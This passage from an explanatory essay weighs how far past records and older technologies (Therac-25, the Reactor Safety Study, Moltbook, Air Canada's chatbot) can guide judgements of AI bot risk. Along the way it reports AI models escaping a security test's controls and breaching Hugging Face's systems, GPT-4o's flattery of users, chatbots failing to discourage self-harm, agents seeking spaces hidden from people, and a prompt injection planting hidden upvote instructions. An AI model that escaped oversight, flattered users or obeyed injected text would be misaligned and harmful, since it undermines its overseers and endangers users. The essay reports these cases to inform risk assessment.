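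Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" reliability can be justified scientifically. But that is enough for many uses of a bot. Many people would accept an agent that makes a mistake in their calendar once in 10,000 requests, and a company can run 30,000 test requests quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the aviation target needs little more than a year of testing. They warned that someone must also check whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Judging a companion bot's advice about a marriage is much harder than checking a calendar entry.

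Developers can also learn more from a test than the number of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a particular bad response, even when the likelihood was tiny. The highest likelihood rose predictably as they added queries, so they could forecast bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

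Their method is for behaviour that testers already have in mind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a running upper limit on the combined probability of failures that testing has not yet found, and developers can stop testing when the limit falls below a threshold they chose beforehand. Either method can make a developer's claim about a bot more credible, but both depend on how closely the test cases resemble what people will ask. Neither helps a customer who has only their own few hundred conversations.

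### When past uses differ from the next one

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that p is the same for every use and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Both assumptions hold for throws of a die, but bots can violate them in several ways.

Companies change bots while people are using them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which wrote that each change had looked beneficial but that together they may have done harm. That July, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler shortly after an update that had relaxed its safety filters, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A user who had 300 good conversations with either bot before its update had a record of a somewhat different bot. Much of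 that record may still have applied, but the user couldn't tell how much. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure probability requires even more testing than a constant one, because testers have to estimate it again for each period.

Uses also differ, so 300 recipes show little about how an agent will handle a tax refund. Many uses by a few people are weaker evidence than they seem. If ten people each have thirty conversations with a companion bot, and whether it harms someone depends mainly on who they are, the 300 conversations count as only about ten independent trials. Ten trials without harm rule out harm rates above 26%, whereas 300 independent trials would rule out rates above 1%. Published tests can have a similar weakness. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses from each model, but from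 only 90 prompts. This is a good test of whether a model answers the same prompt differently on different occasions, but a much weaker test of how it handles the variety of things people ask.

Attackers are a greater problem, because they look for the cases in which the agent is likely to fail. An agent may get through a year of email safely only because nobody has yet written the message that would fool it. Once somebody has, they can send it to a million inboxes, so many failures can happen at once, and a year without any is not evidence that the next week will be safe. Developers' own figures can also mislead. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results of zero or nearly zero that AI companies had reported. One company's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, which are not a substitute for independent trials.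 Even a reported 0% may not mean that nothing went wrong, because four failures in 1,000 trials become 0% when rounded to the nearest whole per cent. Readers can't rule this out unless the company gives the number of trials and explains its rounding.

A record also has to include the failures that nobody noticed at the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking claims that a treatment had no side effects by asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them, how many patients were followed, and for how long. A user will probably hear about a misworded email their agent sent, but may never connect a leaked password with the agent. If users notice only one failure in ten, 300 uses with no noticed failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

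### One user and a billion users

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. If a bot has a billion users and seriously harms one in a million of them each week, that is about 1,000 people a week, or 52,000 a year. Each user's chance of being seriously harmed in a given year is about 1 in 19,000. A person could sensibly accept that risk for themselves and still want their government to do something about it.

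The same multiplication means that a very large group of users can provide useful evidence quickly. A single user would need far longer than a lifetime to detect a one-in-a-million harm, but a billion users would have over a hundred cases on the first day. If the ten million people who downloaded Muse had each used it once without a certain failure, that would rule out a failure rate above about 3 in 10 million, provided the uses were sufficiently alike and someone could see all the results. So premise 3 is wrong that a few months is always too little experience. A popular bot can generate enough experience in days to assess harms that are quick and easy to notice.

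Having many users can't replace years of use when the harm is slow, as it may be for children who grow up with a companion bot. The experience is also scattered among people who mostly never share it with each other. The company may have the conversations but not know what happened afterwards, and each user knows only what happened to them. Insurers have claims data for cars and houses but still lack it for bots. For now, the main public record consists of news stories that volunteers, researchers and officials have collected.

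### What rising incident counts mean

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents in it for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. A separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to collect news reports in several languages, and it counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The database's totals are much lower because human editors check each case. The editors also keep adding cases from earlier years, so the yearly figures are provisional.

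An increase of 55% in a year sounds as though AI became more dangerous. But a count of incidents is the product of three quantities:

incidents on record = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone reports

The same count of reported harms could mean that harm per use fell or that it rose. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and journalists reported the same share of harms as before, harm per use fell by more than a fifth. If use doubled but journalists grew tired of such stories and reported only half as large a share, harm per use rose by 55%.

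Only a small and uneven share of incidents gets reported. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that its reliance on media reports heavily skews its statistics. The media cover deaths and deepfakes of celebrities, but not a mistake that wastes a bookkeeper's afternoon. Journalists' reports also seldom contain enough detail to explain what went wrong. The database's editors have asked the organisations behind the systems for the missing details, but since the editors began recording responses, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. For incidents involving agents, Ezell and colleagues would want the activity logs, which would show what an agent had read before it did something harmful. Companies seldom publish these logs, partly because the logs contain private information.

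Drug regulators have faced this problem for longer. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators explicitly warn in their guidance against using voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is. The reports are useful for showing that a side effect can happen, and AI incident databases are useful in the same way. A parent considering an AI companion for their child can learn from these databases what has gone wrong for other families, but not how often.

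### Estimating harm per conversation

Researchers can sometimes separate the three quantities. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method and tried it on conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compared 2024 with 2025 to see in how many of these conversations the bot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

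The incident databases were nearly useless for measuring scale. Removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's collection left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that each covered large numbers of people, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

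They then estimated exposure, starting from ChatGPT's weekly users, who increased from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were American. Mengesha and colleagues used each company's share of web traffic to scale the numbers up to include other companies' chatbots, and got 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to every week of both years gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

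The last figure needed was how often the bot responded badly. They inferred from OpenAI's comparisons of its own models that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

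Bad responses became more numerous but made up a smaller share of the conversations. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but harm per conversation isn't. To test the result, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of one and a half, and had a computer draw many combinations. The pattern was "mitigating" in 58.6% of them and "escalating" (exposure steady or growing, and harm per conversation rising) in 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% were too close to classify.

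Yearly totals don't show how the number of bad conversations changed within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024 and 29,000 a week in December 2025, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. Between those dates, the weekly number rose far higher, and it fell only when OpenAI changed its models. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a single period. A parent who read in early 2026 that harmful conversations had increased to 4 million would have had an out-of-date picture of ChatGPT.

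The weakest point is that the 0.15%, the shares of bad responses and the improvement all come from OpenAI's account of its own product. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other chatbots behave similarly. That assumption is most doubtful for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and often agree with users when they should challenge them. Most of the widely reported suicides in which people have blamed a chatbot involved teenagers. A bad response also may not injure anyone, and no one knows how many of the 4 million conversations changed what somebody did.

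Still, the estimate is far better than a raw count. Readers can use it to tell a bot that is getting worse from one that is getting more popular, and to see which missing facts would improve the estimate most. But Mengesha and colleagues could not use the method to classify trends in deliberate attacks, such as cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their targets and their failed attempts go unreported.

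### What companies disclose

Companies know more than newspapers do about what their bots have done, and publicly traded companies in the United States must tell investors about important risks. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether these warnings match what later goes wrong. They collected 9,001 incidents and the official filings of 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. A human coder who checked samples mostly agreed with the sorting. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident.

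In half of these, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk when it may cost them money. This would explain why Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, most of which involved driver assistance, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly did not disclose the risk that people would rely too heavily on their chatbots.

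Companies now warn of many more kinds of AI risk than they did in 2022. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in companies' warnings fell from 68% that year to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies have hardly become more forthcoming about actual events, and they reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. When a company warned of a risk both before and after an incident, it usually left the wording alone or changed it without adding anything about that risk.

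Meta's January 2026 filing lists "prompt injection" among its risks. A customer can learn from this that the company considers such attacks possible, but not how many have succeeded. Some of the most popular bots have no filing to check. Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave private companies out of their study, including OpenAI, which had more incidents attributed to it than any company in the study except Alphabet.

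### An event missing from the record

Even a complete record of past use can't include a kind of event that has never happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several of the company's models escaped the controls on an internal security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were agents being tested with reduced safeguards, not bots that consumers could use.

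If Delangue is right, anyone who consulted the incident databases that June would have found no comparable case. They also couldn't have used the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk. The rule requires a number of similar trials, and earlier tests involved less capable models, so it is unclear which of those tests should count. The record of older technologies might fill part of the gap, if any of those technologies is similar enough.

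Specialists had nevertheless worked out that such an attack was possible before they had seen one. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting" (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

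## Whether earlier technologies provide a precedent

When a bot is too new to have a useful record, people can judge it by the record of an older technology. But there are usually several to choose from, and they can support different conclusions. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated this problem in *The Logic of Chance* with a man called John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis. Suppose that nine in ten English people who stay in Madeira are harmed by it, and that nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite decisions about whether Smith should go.

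A reference class is the group of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who went to Madeira, if anyone has counted enough of them. The advice is less helpful for a new bot, because the narrowest class often contains almost no cases.

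### One companion bot in four classes

Suppose a fifteen-year-old wants to talk every evening to a companion bot that remembers earlier conversations. Her parents could class it as software. Nearly all software has faults and most are only a nuisance, so they would expect frequent small failures and perhaps, eventually, a leak of the conversations. They could also class it as a consumer product, like a toy or a bicycle. Very few toys seriously injure a child, so the bot would look very safe.

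If people class a bot as an adviser, it looks much worse. Psychotherapy researchers commonly estimate that 5 to 10% of adult clients are worse off after treatment than before, although the treatment isn't always the cause. People could also compare the bot to an employee, such as a babysitter. Babysitters rarely commit serious misconduct, and parents can check references and dismiss one who upsets their child. But a fault in a bot can affect every family that uses it, rather than the few who hire one bad babysitter.

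These estimates also depend on protections the bot may not have. Toys are safe partly because of safety standards and recalls, and therapists have training and supervisors. Parents can't assume a bot will be as safe as a toy unless it has comparable protections.

The parents can use a different comparison for each risk. Software is a sensible comparison for leaked conversations, and an adviser is a better one for what the bot says about self-harm. The right comparison for the effect of confiding in a bot every night for three years would be teenagers who have done that, but nobody has followed enough of them.

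### Moltbook, a forum for agents

On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, an online forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, though people could read the posts. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the agents' owners told them to join and usually gave them simple personality traits. A timer then prompted each agent every few hours to read new posts and decide whether to write something. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and asked for spaces where people couldn't read their messages.

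Andrej Karpathy called such networks uncharted territory because nobody had connected 150,000 agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, through one lasting, shared forum. AI programs had talked to one another before, but on a smaller scale, as in a 2023 Stanford experiment with 25 simulated characters. Ma quoted Karpathy as calling the network at that scale "simply unprecedented". He expected its indirect effects to be very hard to anticipate. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that Karpathy also told people not to run such agents on their own computers, and said he had been scared even when he ran his in isolation.

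One of the posts that had impressed Karpathy was a request for private spaces. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes other popular posts that were fake, including one in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. Karpathy is an expert on building language models, which is a different skill from spotting a hoax.

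Researchers at the security company Wiz found more ordinary problems. They browsed Moltbook like any other visitor and within minutes found a key in the code of its pages that opened the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone with this key could read 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, take over any of 1.5 million agent accounts, and rewrite posts that other agents would read. Schlicht had said publicly that an AI wrote all the site's code. Moltbook fixed the faults about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz says his company had found the same simple mistake in many other applications built with AI.

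Criminals were also exploiting OpenClaw's "skills", which are add-ons that users can download. Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Nearly all of the malicious ones came with instructions to first install another program, which stole data from Apple computers. Another company, Bitdefender, found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. These figures don't measure a user's chance of infection, which depends on which skills the user downloads.

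Prompt injection was also common. In the Science News Explores article *Bots have their own social network, and it's worrying experts*, Michael Riegler, a researcher in Oslo, described a post that seemed to contain only a friendly greeting but also had hidden instructions for agents to upvote it. This attack has a partial precedent. Attackers have long entered text that databases run as commands, and programmers learned to prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. That remedy doesn't work for language models because they receive both as text.

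Wiz's discovery also cast doubt on how many agents were acting independently. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and Nagli had registered a million agents himself. *On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Cobus Greyling, whose company develops agents for businesses, as saying that nothing on Moltbook happened without explicit human direction.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can prompt one at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and treated results below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and results above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the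 rest fell in between. None of the six themes that had made Moltbook famous started with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li attributes this to owners having to reconnect their agents by hand. But accounts with regular timing made up 47.9% of those active in the first few days after the restart, compared with 9.2% just before the shutdown. Li says these agents didn't need reconnecting, which conflicts with the first explanation. However, several people have admitted writing alarming posts themselves, which is other evidence of human involvement.

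Moltbook was new in letting so many capable agents read and answer one another, but most of what went wrong was familiar: an exposed database, malicious downloads, hoaxes and spam. Someone who treated Moltbook as a hastily built website, and kept any agent with access to their passwords off it, would have avoided most of the trouble without understanding how networks of agents behave.

That doesn't show that networks of agents are safe, because the agents on Moltbook hardly interacted. Li found that almost 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, and that when one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on one of the first's posts only about 1% of the time. Human forums may be a partial precedent even for the agents' collective behaviour. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses 19 million comments and reports many of the same statistical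 patterns as on human forums, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention. But these patterns will be little help in predicting the harm if agents begin to trade or share files with one another.

### The Therac-25

A long safety record can mislead people if the design has changed. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

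The Therac-25 treated tumours near the skin with a weak beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it used a beam about a hundred times stronger and placed a metal target in its path to turn the electrons into X-rays. Without the target, the strong beam could kill a patient. An older model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that blocked the beam when the parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of which came from the older machines, as Leveson explains in a later book.

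In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within a few seconds. The software didn't register the whole correction, and the machine gave the patient an overdose by firing the strong beam with no target in place. The hospital had already treated more than 500 patients with this machine, but by the rule of three, 500 treatments without an accident only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 170, with 95% confidence. Three weeks later, a second patient received an overdose in the same way. The manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, but the hospital's physicist and the operator eventually did, by practising until they could type the correction fast enough.

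The Therac-20 turned out to have the same fault. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use one had often typed in unusual ways and blown its fuses. The protective circuits stopped the beam each time, so the fault seemed only a nuisance. The Therac-20's good record was evidence that the software was safe when combined with those circuits, but the manufacturer had removed them from the newer machine.

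The company's own estimates were a poor guide to the risk. Its 1983 safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, but it left out programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a small switch and modified the machine. It claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

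A chatbot that someone has used for years has a record rather like the Therac-20's. Its mistakes do little harm because the user reads each answer before acting on it, which does the same job as the Therac-20's protective circuits. An agent that acts without asking lacks this check. When a company advertises an agent as building on its trusted chatbot, a lay person can reasonably ask what used to catch the chatbot's mistakes and whether it is still there.

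### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had no record of the accident they feared most, a reactor meltdown that spread radiation over a populated area. Earlier estimates of the likelihood of a major accident differed widely, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. An estimate from the mid-1960s allowed for up to one major accident in every 500 years of a reactor's operation, while another ranged from one in 100 million years to one in ten quadrillion. Experts also disagreed about how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down in an emergency. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

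The US government then asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to lead a study that eventually employed nearly 60 experts. They used fault trees, which are diagrams that start with an accident and work back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Pumps and valves had failure records even though meltdowns didn't. Suppose that cooling stops only if two pumps fail, and that each pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times:

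1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

But if a cable fire disables both pumps once in every 10,000 times, cooling fails about a hundred times as often as this calculation suggests. The calculated failure rate therefore depends on whether the engineers thought to include the fire.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in October 1975. Its press release put the chance that someone living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. After complaints, the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The study had too little data and had dealt poorly with single causes that disable several parts at once, so the true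 risk could be higher than it estimated. The risk could also be lower, because the study had not accounted for people's ability to improvise, as the staff of the Browns Ferry power station had done during a fire in 1975.

The reviewers were sure, however, that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Even Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the study's results, argued that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13, though it also argued that the study had most likely overestimated the average risk by a factor of 12. In January 1979, the Commission's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing any endorsement of the study's summary. The Commission no longer regarded the overall estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

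Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident, as NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) points out. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the Commission's priorities didn't adequately reflect these findings. The experts had understood how a reactor might fail much better than they had understood the likelihood of failure.

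A fault tree for an AI agent would have the same weakness, and attackers would make its probabilities even less reliable. A specialist's account of how an agent could leak someone's email may therefore be worth acting on even if the estimated probability is little better than a guess.

### Who answers for a chatbot's false statement

Older rules can settle who must pay for a harm even when nobody knows how likely it is. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the journey. Moffatt applied after flying and did not receive the reduction.

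The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024 under the existing law of negligent misrepresentation. Under this law, a business can be liable if it owes someone a duty of care and carelessly gives them false information, and they lose money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site less than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

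The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts. It is also a weaker guide to personal agents, because the chatbot spoke for the airline, while an agent that books a flight acts for the traveller. If the agent misunderstands a fare, the airline has made no false statement, and the agent maker's terms may hold the user responsible, as Meta's do for Muse.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for learning from the past in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects on society will take decades to unfold. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

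Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from the time people need to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged buildings and jobs around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are costly. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. If such risks make organisations cautious, they will find many failures while the stakes are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect familiar precautions to keep working, such as monitoring a system and limiting what it can access. Much of the protection can lie outside the AI. An email filter, for example, can block a fraudulent message whether a person or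 an AI wrote it.

Critics can reply that AI differs from earlier technologies in its generality, speed and autonomy. The Therac-25 had two modes, and its makers still missed a dangerous combination. An AI agent accepts almost any request, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. It is therefore hard to find one precedent for a whole agent, but people can still find precedents for particular tasks.

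Speed is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument relies on having time to learn. Millions of people downloaded Muse within months of its release, and a company can change an agent for all its users overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that downloading an agent is different from depending on it, since many people who install one may only let it set reminders. But these users are relying on their own caution rather than on an institution that has already learned from other people's accidents.

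Agents are autonomous in a way that electricity isn't, because they choose their next step. Automatic systems that react to one another do have some precedents. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs helped to drive American share prices down sharply, and prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. But those programs could only trade. The escape of OpenAI's models from a security test is much harder to compare with anything in the history of electricity or the internet. Even so, engineers have long studied how safety barriers fail, and the familiar advice not to rely on a single barrier still applies.

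So a person can learn a lot from older technologies about some of a bot's risks and almost nothing about others.

| Risk | Closest precedent | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| A bot's maker leaves users' data exposed | Unprotected databases on other websites | Good |
| An add-on for an agent steals data | Malicious downloads for computers and phones | Good |
| A company's chatbot misinforms a customer | False statements on company websites | Good on who pays, partial on how often it happens |
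| A stranger's text takes control of an agent | Attacks that disguise commands as data | Partial, because the old remedy doesn't work |
| An agent acts on a mistake its user would have caught | Chatbot errors and the Therac-25 | Partial, because a safeguard is missing |
| A lonely adult comes to depend on a companion bot | Dependence on a therapist or friend | Partial |
| Large numbers of capable agents cause harm together | Trading programs, which had far narrower abilities | Almost none |
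| A child grows up confiding in a companion bot | No group that anyone has followed to adulthood | None |

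## What lay people judge differently from experts

Even if past cases showed the exact likelihood of a harm, people would still have to decide whether to accept the risk. Suppose two parents agree that a companion bot has a 1 in 200 chance of making their daughter lonelier over the next year. Her father thinks help with her shyness is worth that risk, but her mother doesn't want a company's product to act as her daughter's friend, however small the risk. A psychologist with better data couldn't settle their argument, because they already agree on how likely the harm is.

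Whether someone finds a risk acceptable depends on its likelihood and severity, but also on the benefit, who gets it, and whether the people at risk had any choice. Lay people and experts can therefore disagree about a bot because lay people misjudge the likelihood or severity of harm, because experts do, or because the two groups want different things. Only lay mistakes about likelihood or severity support the sceptic's second premise, that non-technical people lack the knowledge to assess a bot's risk. Surveys often leave the reason unclear, because researchers ask how risky or worrying something is, and people's answers combine how likely or severe they think the harm is with whether they find the risk acceptable.

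### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied what people mean when they call something risky. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), they asked experts and three groups of lay people (students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a service club) to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and an item twenty times as risky a 200. The instructions specified which deaths to count, such as those of cyclists hit by cars.

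For 25 of the items, the researchers could compare the ratings with estimates of how many deaths each item caused per year. The experts' average ratings followed the estimates so closely that they seemed to treat risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. The lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Students and League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest item, while the experts ranked it much lower and ranked surgery, X-rays and swimming higher than lay people did.

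Some of this gap came from different beliefs about disasters. Almost 40% of the lay people whose estimates the researchers analysed expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The researchers contrasted these figures with the Reactor Safety Study, in which the worst credible accident killed 3,300 people promptly and had odds of 2,000,000 to 1 against it happening in a given year. The lay estimates may well have been too high, but the study was a poor guide to how far off they were, because the US regulator disowned its summary and the count of prompt deaths leaves out later deaths from cancer.

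The researchers could predict the ratings of students and League members almost perfectly from their beliefs about deaths, how much people dreaded each hazard, and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal. The experts' ratings were not related to any of the nine characteristics in the study, which included dread, familiarity and whether people take the risk voluntarily. Lay people saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and unfamiliar, but saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as much more voluntary and familiar.

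*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews this research and describes two main dimensions in how people see hazards. The first is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic. The second is how unknown the hazard is, which is high if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Lay people's ratings of risk followed dread most closely. Slovic accepted that lay people sometimes lack information, but argued that their idea of risk also includes legitimate concerns that experts tend to leave out.

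One of these concerns is whether a risk is voluntary. Someone who lets an agent read their email accepts the risk of a leak, but they also impose it on a friend who has written to them in confidence. It is reasonable to object more strongly on the friend's behalf, even if a leak is equally likely to hurt either of them.

Unfamiliarity is harder to defend as a reason for concern. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* describes a poll from 2000, when Germany had just found its first few cows with mad cow disease. In the poll, 85% of Germans called the disease a serious threat to public health, compared with only 40% of people in Britain, where it had killed more than 100 people. The British had lived with the disease for 14 years. Users of a new bot could make both mistakes, fearing it at first because it is unfamiliar and then relaxing because a few months have passed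 without trouble. Dread may also be a poor warning of harm from a companion bot, because companies design these bots to be pleasant.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Scientists and officials have often explained such disagreements by saying that the public doesn't know enough and would come to agree with the experts if it learned more science. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a book on lay knowledge, gives this view some support. The reviewer pointed out that the local people in the book's studies had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. But even this reviewer accepted that scientists had ignored what the Cumbrian sheep farmers told them after the Chernobyl disaster.

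Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), used long interviews with the farmers to reconstruct what happened after storms washed radioactive caesium onto the British uplands in May 1986. Scientists and politicians first dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria. Scientists were confident that three weeks would be enough, because they expected the soil to bind the caesium so that lambs would take it in only once. This happens in the clay soils that earlier researchers had studied, but the fells have acid peat, from which plants keep taking up caesium, so the sheep kept eating it.

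The restrictions initially covered more than four million sheep across Britain and Northern Ireland, and the last ended 26 years later (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). In the first summer, scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs until the radiation fell. But hill farms have too little valley grass to feed all the year's lambs into the autumn, and Wynne found that some farmers who waited also lost compensation because they hadn't sold in time.

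The scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the hillside would help. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

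The farmers' knowledge had limits too, since it took scientists to trace the mistake about caesium in peat. Wynne argues more broadly that people judge official advice partly by how the institution behind it has behaved. The farmers could not check the chemistry, but they could see that a confident three-week forecast had failed and that nobody would admit the error. A person who can't inspect a bot can judge its maker's assurances the same way.

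People also make mistakes in this kind of judgement. Wynne reports that many farmers accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming, but his own explanation is that the scientists had used the wrong soil model. Some farmers also suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex. They had some reason to, because Sellafield had a history of leaks and secrecy and, as Nisbet notes, nobody had measured radioactivity in those uplands before Chernobyl.

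### How the public and AI experts compare

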